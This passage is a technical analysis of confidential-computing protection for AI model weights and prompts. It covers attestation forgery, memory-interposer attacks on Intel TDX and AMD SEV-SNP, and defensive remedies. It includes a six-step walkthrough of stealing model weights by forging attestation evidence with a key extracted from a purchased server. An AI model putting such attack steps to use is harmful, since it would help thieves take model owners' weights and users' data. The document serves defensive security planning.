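On TDX, dropping selected writes lets an attacker-controlled virtual machine reach any address in memory. What it can do there depends on the server's integrity mode. The default is logical integrity. The alternative, cryptographic integrity, also detects changes that one virtual machine makes to memory encrypted under another's key.

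| DDRop result | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Read another virtual machine's memory | Works | Stopped |
| Switch another virtual machine into debug mode | Works, with a 50% chance per attempt | Stopped |
| Give the attacker's own virtual machine a false measurement | Works | Works |

The stronger mode is worth turning on because it protects an enclave that already holds the weights and prompts, but it does not protect the key release. An attacker can start their own program, replace its measurement with the approved enclave's, and obtain valid evidence from the processor. This works in both modes because the attacker changes only memory encrypted under their own machine's key.

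### From one broken machine to the whole model

Forged evidence lets an attacker steal the model without attacking the service that runs it. Suppose the KMS in the running example accepts version 8 of the enclave program on any up-to-date Intel TDX server. A theft could go as follows:

1. The attacker obtains the encrypted 2 TB file and the wrapped data key, perhaps from a badly protected storage bucket.
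2. They buy a server of the accepted type and extract its attestation key in a private workshop.
3. They ask the KMS for the data key and receive a fresh nonce.
4. They sign false evidence that contains version 8's measurement, current firmware, debug mode off, and a hash of the nonce and their own public key.
5. The KMS finds that every value is correct and encrypts the data key to the attacker's public key.
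6. The attacker decrypts the data key, and then the weights.

The attack used none of the provider's 200 servers. Their guards, cameras and up-to-date firmware made no difference, because the KMS accepted a machine somewhere else. The nonce and the attested public key did not help either. They prove that the evidence is fresh and belongs to a particular key, provided that the hardware signs only accurate data, but here no hardware checked the contents.

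The attacker still has to reach the KMS and meet any other conditions, such as having an account with permission to decrypt. Under the threat model, a hostile host can do this, but an outsider would have to steal credentials. The hardware costs little compared with the value of the AI model.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated a similar attack chain on Secret Network, whose validators all keep the same master key in their enclaves. The researchers extracted a private key from one node and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network. An inference service has the same weakness if every server receives the same data key.

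Prompts are less exposed to an attacker elsewhere, who would also have to intercept the hospital's connections.

### The chip makers' exclusion of physical attacks

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan to fix TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel also considers such attacks out of scope, and that Intel told them microcode cannot change the memory-encryption engine in current processors. DDRop exploits the lack of freshness protection in the same engines, so fully fixing it would probably also require new hardware.

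AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack that could let researchers run their own code on AMD's security processor. AMD also considers this attack outside its threat model, but issued a fix as an additional layer of defence. Servers with the fix report it in a field that a verifier can check.

De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data "even from the cloud provider", which has physical access to its own machines. They name three ways in which an attacker could get the brief access that DDRop needs:

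- a dishonest technician or contractor with access to the racks
- tampering while a server or memory module is in transit
- a legal order that compels the provider to allow access

The chip makers' position is coherent if the customer trusts the provider's physical security but not its administrators or software. It does not suit a model owner who regards the provider as a possible attacker or places the model on a customer's premises. The theft above also shows that trusting the provider is not enough. A model owner may choose a provider with excellent physical security, but the KMS cannot determine from the evidence alone whether a server is in that provider's building or under an attacker's physical control.

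Because Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their threat models, their current server processors do not appear to meet RAND's SL4 condition or to cover everything in the Confidential Computing Consortium's scope.

### Planted flaws and stolen signing keys

The attacks so far exploit mistakes or compromises in the design. A chip maker's employee, or an intruder in its network, could also plant a flaw deliberately. This risk is systemic, and the model owner has no practical way to check the chip itself for such a flaw.

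Such a flaw could be very small. AMD attributes Fabricked to firmware that did not check whether certain settings were locked. Nothing suggests that anyone omitted this check on purpose, but an insider could leave out a similar one, and outsiders could not tell the omission from a mistake. Undocumented features make such flaws easier to hide. StackWarp depends on an undocumented setting that Zhang and colleagues found by systematic testing, and BreakFAST depends on an undocumented component that Giersfeld and colleagues had to reverse-engineer.

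Publishing firmware source code helps reviewers find accidental and planted flaws. AMD has released the source of its SEV firmware for one generation of server processors. Reviewing that source would not reveal a flaw in the silicon or in the parts of the firmware that remain closed.

An attacker can also steal the keys whose signatures make attestation evidence trustworthy, without attacking the chips themselves. The damage depends on which key they steal.

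| Stolen key | Evidence the thief can forge | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| One chip's attestation key | Evidence that appears to come from that chip | Reject that chip |
| The maker's key for certifying chips | Evidence from any number of invented chips | Replace the certificates of every genuine chip |
| The maker's key for signing firmware | Valid evidence from real chips running malicious firmware | Reject all firmware signed with that key |

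TEE.fail showed that an attacker can steal a single chip's key with cheap equipment. The chip maker's keys should be much harder to steal, since the maker can keep them offline in guarded hardware, but their theft would affect every customer at once. Intel's design concentrates the risk further. Chuang and colleagues point out that SGX and TDX attestation both rely on one Intel-signed enclave, so a malicious version of that enclave could certify false evidence for either technology.

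None of these responses works until somebody discovers the theft. A thief who needs only one data key can finish long before then.

### Firmware minimums, known machines and two vendors

A model owner cannot fix a flaw in a processor, but it can be stricter about the evidence its KMS accepts. The table compares how well three remedies work against different attackers.

| Remedy | Host running unpatched firmware | Key extracted from the attacker's own server | Interposer in one of the provider's servers |
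|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum firmware version | Stops attacks that the firmware fixes | Little help | No help |
| List of known machines | Stops outsiders, but not the provider | Stops it | No help |
| Evidence from two vendors | Makes forgery harder, but does not protect memory | Makes forgery harder | Makes forgery harder, but does not protect memory |

#### Minimum firmware versions

Requiring a minimum firmware version works well against the routing attacks. An AMD processor's signing key changes with its firmware, so a host that forges a measurement on old firmware cannot make the evidence appear to come from patched firmware.

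Setting the minimum correctly takes care, because the evidence contains a separate version for each part of the firmware. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives the hexadecimal values for Fabricked, and AMD (2026) gives those for BreakFAST.

| Flaw | Minimum for EPYC 9004 | Minimum for EPYC 9005 |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | SEV-SNP firmware 1C | SEV-SNP firmware 5 |
| BreakFAST | Security processor's boot loader C | Security processor's operating system 2 |
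| Staleus | None listed | None listed |

A KMS that checked only the SEV-SNP firmware might accept a machine without the BreakFAST fix. AMD released the Staleus fix in the same packages as the others, but because the value is missing, an owner should ask AMD how a verifier can confirm the fix. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* also sets a minimum microcode version to protect against StackWarp.

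AMD sent server makers the fixes for EPYC 9005 on 26 November 2025 but published its notices on Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus between 14 April and 9 June 2026. For at least 139 days, an owner who waited for public advice would have kept accepting firmware that AMD knew to be vulnerable. An owner can avoid this delay by requiring the newest firmware soon after each release, if the provider can update its servers in time. Mior is harder to manage because the researchers published it before the date when AMD planned to supply platform firmware to server makers.

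#### A list of known machines

The TEE.fail attacker had up-to-date firmware, so requiring a minimum version would not have excluded them, but accepting only specific individual chips would have. In the running example, the KMS would list the provider's 200 servers and reject the attacker's own server, even if its evidence looked valid. Chuang and colleagues recommend this approach and report that several blockchain services are adopting it. Some are also adding proof of a machine's physical location.

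The list should contain each chip's public key, not just its serial number. Someone who stole the maker's certification key could forge a certificate with a listed serial number, but could not sign with the real chip's key. On AMD processors, the owner would have to replace the listed keys after every firmware patch. The owner would also need a reliable way to collect the new keys, because a hostile provider could add a machine that the attacker has already compromised.

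A list cannot stop a provider from attacking one of its listed servers, but it forces the attack to take place in a known building, where an inspection might find the interposer. It also makes the KMS's records more useful, because the owner can see which server requested the data key and compare the request with that server's restarts.

#### Evidence from two vendors

The owner could also require evidence from two makers' hardware. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attacker has an independent 5% chance of being able to forge each maker's evidence. The result depends on how the KMS combines them:

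- If it accepts evidence from either maker, the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.
- If it requires evidence from both, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.05², or 0.25%.

Supporting more kinds of hardware for convenience therefore increases the risk, while requiring two kinds together reduces it. Apple requires two kinds together for the Google Cloud machines in its Private Cloud Compute service.

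The 0.25% figure is too optimistic if both makers share a weakness. TEE.fail and DDRop affected Intel and AMD processors because both makers' memory encryption omits the same protections. Pairing a processor with a separate security chip that keeps its keys in internal memory would be better, because an interposer on the server's memory could not observe those keys. The two pieces of evidence must also refer to the same machine, or an attacker can combine forged and borrowed evidence, as in TEE.fail.

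Two-vendor evidence protects the decision to release the key, but once the key is released, the weights are in one machine's memory. If that machine has a flaw like Staleus, or an interposer on its memory, the host can still read the weights.

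## What the service provider must guarantee and how it can be checked

Strict checks before key release do not end a model owner's dependence on the provider, which goes on running the machines that hold the decrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list what the provider has to guarantee:

- **Isolation:** the hardware keeps all other software, including the operating system and hypervisor, out of the enclave.
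- **An uncompromised root of trust:** nobody has copied the private key behind the attestation evidence.
- **Correct measurement:** the platform hashes the software that actually started and signs that result.
- **Restricted operator access:** the provider's staff cannot reach the decrypted data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat this guarantee as optional.

### Access to the machines and access to the controls

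In cloud computing, the data plane is the running machines and the data on them, and the control plane is the administrative interfaces that create, copy, reconfigure and shut down those machines. A provider can keep its staff out of the data plane by installing no management programs inside customers' virtual machines, but staff with control-plane access can still do a lot of damage.

| Control-plane action | What it could achieve | What limits it |
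|---|---|---|
| Start an extra copy of the enclave | Another machine with the weights, which the provider can attack without disturbing the service | A KMS that limits how many enclaves receive the key |
| Start machines from a saved copy | Several enclaves with the same supposedly secret keys | New keys at every start |
| Change an access role or key policy | Decryption outside the enclave | A KMS that the provider does not control |
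| Move the enclave to another machine | Execution on a machine the attacker has prepared | Fresh evidence after each move, and a list of known machines |
| Shut the machines down | An outage | A contract, and spare machines elsewhere |

Attestation does not reveal an extra copy of the approved program, because the copy runs unchanged on genuine hardware. If an operator starts a 201st server in the running example, the KMS receives valid evidence and releases the data key. The model owner can catch this only by comparing the number of key releases with the number of servers it ordered.

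Moving a running enclave also depends on complicated processor software. Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature* reports that Google's cloud security team spent five months in 2025 examining such code with Intel. They concentrated on live migration, which moves a running TDX virtual machine between hosts, and on virtual machines nested inside others. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* lists five vulnerabilities and another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements. One vulnerability let a hostile hypervisor take over a confidential virtual machine completely. Intel has patched all five. The review helped every TDX customer, but this threat model also treats the provider as a possible attacker, which could exploit a flaw it learns of before the patch.

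### What supports each guarantee

| Guarantee | What hardware evidence shows | What an outside audit can add | What rests on contract or reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | That it is on, and the firmware version | Flaws in the design and code | Flaws that nobody has found |
| Uncompromised root of trust | Nothing, since a thief with the key can sign equally convincing evidence | How the key's owner stores and uses it | That nobody has copied the key |
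| Correct measurement | The result | Whether it matches an independent build | That every machine measures in the same way |
| No operator access to running machines | Whether the measured image allows logins | Whether the provider's tools and access rules do | That the provider does not change them later |
| Restricted control-plane access | Very little | The access rules at the time of the audit | Most of it |
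| Physical custody | Nothing by default | Building security at the time of the visit | Most of it |

Hardware evidence is the only assurance that a customer can check at every connection. An audit describes a system at one point in time, and its quality depends on what the provider lets the auditors see. Contractual compensation may help a hospital with its costs after a breach, but it cannot recover stolen weights. The model owner should therefore rely on contracts mainly for availability, where compensation is a reasonable remedy.

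### Amazon's promise of no operator access

Pattern Labs and Anthropic use AWS's Nitro System as their example of restricted operator access. Amazon designed it to prevent its own operators from accessing customers' machines at all, and included that guarantee in Nitro's service terms. Outsiders can't easily check such a claim, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic also cite a 2023 review by NCC Group, a security consultancy, as third-party verification.

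This combination of design, contract and audit is much better than a privacy policy. But Amazon also makes the Nitro hardware, writes the hypervisor and signs the attestation evidence, so a model owner that suspects Amazon cannot resolve that suspicion through attestation. The owner has to rely mostly on the outside review, which is now three years old. Before placing valuable weights on Nitro, the owner should ask for a recent review that covers the current hypervisor and the control plane.

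### NCC Group's review of Confidential Space

Google's Confidential Space runs a customer's container in a confidential virtual machine. *Public Report* (Gazdag, 2022), NCC Group's first review of the system, found no vulnerabilities in the components examined. *Confidential Space Security Assessment* (Pey, Gazdag and Costa, 2025) describes a 34-person-day review of a version that uses Intel TDX, a separate verifier run by Intel, and Amazon's access controls. The assessment did not cover Intel TDX itself.

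The reviewers found no major vulnerabilities. Of the 12 issues they reported, seven were low severity and five were informational, and their report records no fixes. Most of the issues concerned what an intruder could do after getting in. For example, Google had turned on AppArmor, which restricts what programs may do, but had supplied no rules for it to enforce. Such gaps matter less here than on an ordinary server because each virtual machine serves only one container, so an intruder in the container already has the confidential data.

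Confidential Space has a debug image that allows remote login. If the model owner's access policy on AWS omits the check for a production image, an operator can run the approved program on the debug image, log in and take the program's credentials. Pey and colleagues list no existing control that would prevent this mistake.

They also copied an attestation token, the signed result of a successful check, from a production machine to a computer outside Google's cloud and exchanged it there for an access token valid for about 51 minutes. They rated the issue as informational and had to write a special program to send the token out, but a parsing bug in an approved program could also let an attacker send it out. The reference design is safer against this attack because its KMS encrypts the data key to the enclave's own public key, so a stolen token would not be enough to obtain the key.

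Intel's separate verifier prevents Google from skipping the check, but Google still decides what passes it. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values that Google signs, and Intel enforces those values as its default policy. Pey and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that Intel's verifier and Amazon's storage remove the need for implicit trust in Google. They themselves describe how an insider with access to Google's reference values could make Intel's verifier accept altered firmware, and they recommend that several people approve every change. By their account, an attacker inside Intel's service would also need an accomplice at Google.

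### NCC Group's review of Private AI Compute

NCC Group spent more time on Private AI Compute, the service in which Google processes personal data on its own TPUs. According to its report for Google, ten consultants worked 100 person-days, and the technical work ran from April to September 2025. They reported 11 findings, of which three were medium severity, four low and four informational.

| Finding | Severity | Google's response |
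|---|---|---|
| An attacker can exhaust memory with a flood of messages | Medium | Fix in development |
| An attacker can exhaust memory with oversized attestation data | Medium | Fix in development |
| Timing can link a request to a user | Medium | Many simultaneous users make this difficult; a mitigation was also in development |
| The encrypted session does not verify a full record of its own messages | Low | Designing a fix |

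The report's summary rates the risk of exhaustion attacks as low, but its table of findings rates both memory attacks as medium. Neither attack exposes private data.

The review's limits matter more than these findings. The consultants lacked the permissions to inspect crash handling, so they watched over a shared screen as Google crashed three programs, none of which produced a memory dump. They gave more than 370 permitted outgoing connections what they called a light-touch review, and Google acknowledged that a malicious program could ignore the connection restrictions anyway. They considered the administrators' access rules appropriate but did not check how Google had implemented them. The review also excluded AMD SEV-SNP, the platform under the service's front-end servers. Researchers disclosed six attacks on SEV-SNP in 2026.

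Google's design depends on a central system, Borg Prime, which checks each server's attestation evidence and issues a signed credential that the other servers accept. A compromise of Borg Prime, of the system that holds the front-end servers' decryption key, or of the TPU hardware could expose users' data, but each has procedures to stop a single insider from compromising it to that extent. Google as a whole, however, could have Borg Prime issue a false credential to an altered server that copies everything it receives. NCC Group concludes that users have strong protection from malicious insiders but none from a decision by the entire company.

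It considers this unavoidable, because whoever designs the chip that processes plaintext can build in a hidden leak. It knew of no commercially reasonable safeguard that Google had left out. Apple's requirement of two independent roots of trust, announced seven months later, may be such a safeguard. It would prevent one company from issuing false credentials alone, though a chip designer could still hide a leak.

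Private AI Compute has one protection outside Google's control. Requests pass through relays run by Cloudflare or Fastly, which hide the user's IP address from Google. This makes it hard to single out one person's prompts, even with an altered server. NCC Group notes that a court order covering both Google and the relay company could defeat this protection.

### Policies without proof

Many inference providers offer much less than this and ask customers to rely on a policy. A common one is zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts and answers routinely after processing them. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) of the security company Dragos tested such promises by sending two million prompts containing canary tokens, which are traceable secrets with no legitimate use. Each prompt included a unique web address and false AWS credentials for an empty account (*Data processing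 incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, 2026). When somebody used the credentials, the researchers could tell which prompt that person had read.

Moore found breaches at three providers and cases in which companies ignored zero-retention settings. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language summary, gives further details:

- None of the three providers knew of the breach until the researchers told them.
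- At one, thieves took every request that the researchers sent during several short periods, and tried some credentials within hours.
- At the other two, the stolen requests included some marked for zero retention.
- A Chinese AI laboratory's systems retrieved web addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its model, and from about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection.

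OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many inference providers. In response to the findings, it removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some of them as a precaution, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). An endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model. The findings did not show a breach of OpenRouter itself. By 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the three providers it removed. *OpenRouter 下架三家服务商、撤销 125 个端点零数据留存资格* (杨, 2026) reports that Together, another provider, disclosed a leak of prompts in June and July 2026.

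MiniMax gave a more innocent explanation for its part. Its security monitoring had saved web addresses from some requests and opened some of them automatically, including addresses from zero-retention requests. MiniMax turned the monitoring off for the affected routes and deleted the saved addresses. The customer's zero-retention setting had apparently not reached the monitoring system, so a provider can break its promise unintentionally.

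Canary tokens are a useful check because they do not depend on a chip maker or on the provider's cooperation, but silence proves little. If a provider leaks a fraction *f* of its prompts and thieves try a fraction *u* of the credentials they find, the chance that *n* canaries all stay silent is

(1 − *fu*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *f* is 1% and *u* is 10%, a hospital that sent 1,000 canaries would miss the leak 37% of the time, and one that sent 5,000 would miss it 0.7% of the time. The formula assumes independent leaks, so it understates the risk of missing a breach that lasts only a few days. A thief who wants medical records and ignores cloud credentials would never trigger an alarm.

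Confidential inference would have prevented some of these failures. If the customer encrypts a prompt to a key held inside an attested enclave, resellers and intruders on the provider's ordinary servers see only ciphertext. A monitoring system like MiniMax's could still open web addresses if it ran inside the enclave, and customers could discover this only if somebody reviewed the measured code.

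### Cohere's Model Vault

Cohere launched the encrypted version of Model Vault on 16 September 2026, at no extra charge to existing Model Vault customers. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, links the encrypted version's appeal to disputes over what data AI companies keep. Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton had reportedly restricted their use of Anthropic's models after the company changed its retention policy.

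Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes two ways for a program on the customer's own computers to check the service, depending on the processor:

- **On AMD processors,** the program sends a fresh challenge and checks the processor's evidence itself. Nvidia's attestation service checks the GPU.
- **On Intel processors,** Intel's verifier checks the evidence and issues a token that expires within minutes. The customer's program checks the token.

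The AMD route requires less trust in others, because no outside service checks the processor's evidence. On the Intel route, customers can ask Intel to prove that its verifier was running unmodified code, using evidence from Intel's own SGX enclaves. This proof protects against a dishonest operator of the verifier, but not against Intel or anyone who can forge SGX evidence, as TEE.fail did.

The table compares the division of responsibilities with the other services.

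| Service | Maker of the isolating hardware | Who checks the evidence | Who sets the reference values |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Amazon | The customer or Amazon's KMS | The customer |
| Google Private AI Compute | AMD for the front-end servers, Google for the TPUs | Google | Google |
| Google Confidential Space with TDX | Intel | Intel or Google | Google for the firmware and system image, the customer for its own program |
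| Cohere on AMD | AMD and Nvidia | The customer, with Nvidia for the GPU | Cohere, with Nvidia for the GPU |
| Cohere on Intel | Intel and Nvidia | Intel | Cohere, for the software stack |

Cohere separates the roles more than Google does in Private AI Compute, but Cohere still writes both the software and the list of accepted measurements. It publishes each list as a signed release. The customer's program accepts an AMD release only after checking its signature, which ties the release to a public log, so Cohere can't secretly give one customer a different list. Someone outside Cohere still has to read the source code and rebuild the software.

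It is less clear whether outsiders can do that for the entire service. Cohere's documentation describes the code as open source and reproducible, but Kerner reported at the launch that Cohere was still planning to publish the full serving stack. A hospital should confirm that the published code covers everything that handles its prompts. If it does, the hospital can verify a zero-retention promise for the software inside the enclave. Customers of the providers in Moore's test could not verify such a promise from a settings page.

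### Tying the evidence to a known data centre

None of these checks shows where the machine is, so the server could be in an attacker's workshop. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence from a trusted platform module (TPM) whose certificate the cloud provider issues. The certificate shows that the provider recognises the machine as its own.

Suppose the KMS accepted evidence from the confidential virtual machine and the TPM separately. An attacker could run the virtual machine on their own server and forward TPM evidence from a server in a real data centre. Proof of Cloud prevents this mix-and-match attack by linking the two:

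1. At start-up, the server measures its firmware and hypervisor and records the results in the physical TPM.
2. A virtual TPM, a software version that serves the confidential virtual machine, creates a signing key. The key works only while the recorded measurements match the approved ones, and the physical TPM signs a statement that identifies it.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key into its TDX evidence.
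4. The verifier sends a nonce and receives evidence from both sources. It checks the provider's certificate, the hash of the key and whether the two sets of boot measurements agree.

Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX and proved the link secure against an attacker who controls all the host's software. In that version, the customer rents a whole physical server. With ordinary confidential virtual machines, the provider also runs the virtual TPM, so the guarantee depends more on the provider's honesty. The design does not yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks suitable registers for measuring software after launch.

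The proof also assumes that nobody can forge the processor's signature. An attacker who had extracted a TDX key from their own server might rent a machine from the approved provider, obtain genuine TPM evidence there and forge matching TDX evidence. TEE.fail demonstrates a similar attack with borrowed GPU evidence. To block this, the KMS could also require the processor's identifier to appear on the provider's list.

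Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement takes a related approach, in which an organisation signs a statement that it owns a particular processor. This shows who owns the machine but not whether its hypervisor is an approved version. Rezabek and colleagues recommend using both. Either can reveal more than a customer wants to disclose. For example, a TPM's certificates may include the cloud region. The virtual machine can avoid this by comparing the evidence internally and reporting only whether it matched.

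### Insiders and court orders

Proof of Cloud trusts the data centre to guard the servers. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain by tampering with its own servers. This argument is plausible for a large provider and an ordinary customer's data, but weaker for a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It also does not cover a technician who acts alone, because the technician does not bear the company's losses. If a technician installed an interposer, the evidence would remain valid, since the server would still be the provider's own machine running approved software.

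The argument also fails when a government compels the provider to cooperate. The provider then has little choice, and if the order is secret its reputation may not suffer. What such an order could obtain depends on who receives it:

| Recipient of the order | What it could be made to provide |
|---|---|
| Cloud provider | The encrypted model, traffic records, physical access to servers, or a shutdown |
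| Developer of the enclave program | A new release with a hidden leak |
| Chip maker | False attestation evidence or signed malicious firmware |
| Operator of the KMS | The data key, or a change to the release policy |

Countries differ on whether a court could lawfully require each of these. For example, Cohere's *Supported Models* lists the United States as a location for encrypted vaults, so a foreign hospital would have to consider American court orders to the data centre as well as orders from courts at home.

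A model owner can make a single legal order less useful by dividing these roles among companies in different countries. If the owner keeps control of the KMS and the list of accepted measurements, an order to the cloud provider yields only ciphertext unless the authorities also attack the hardware. A public log and a waiting period for new releases also help against a leak that a developer was compelled to add. Neither measure helps once an enclave has the key and somebody with an interposer has lawful access to the rack.
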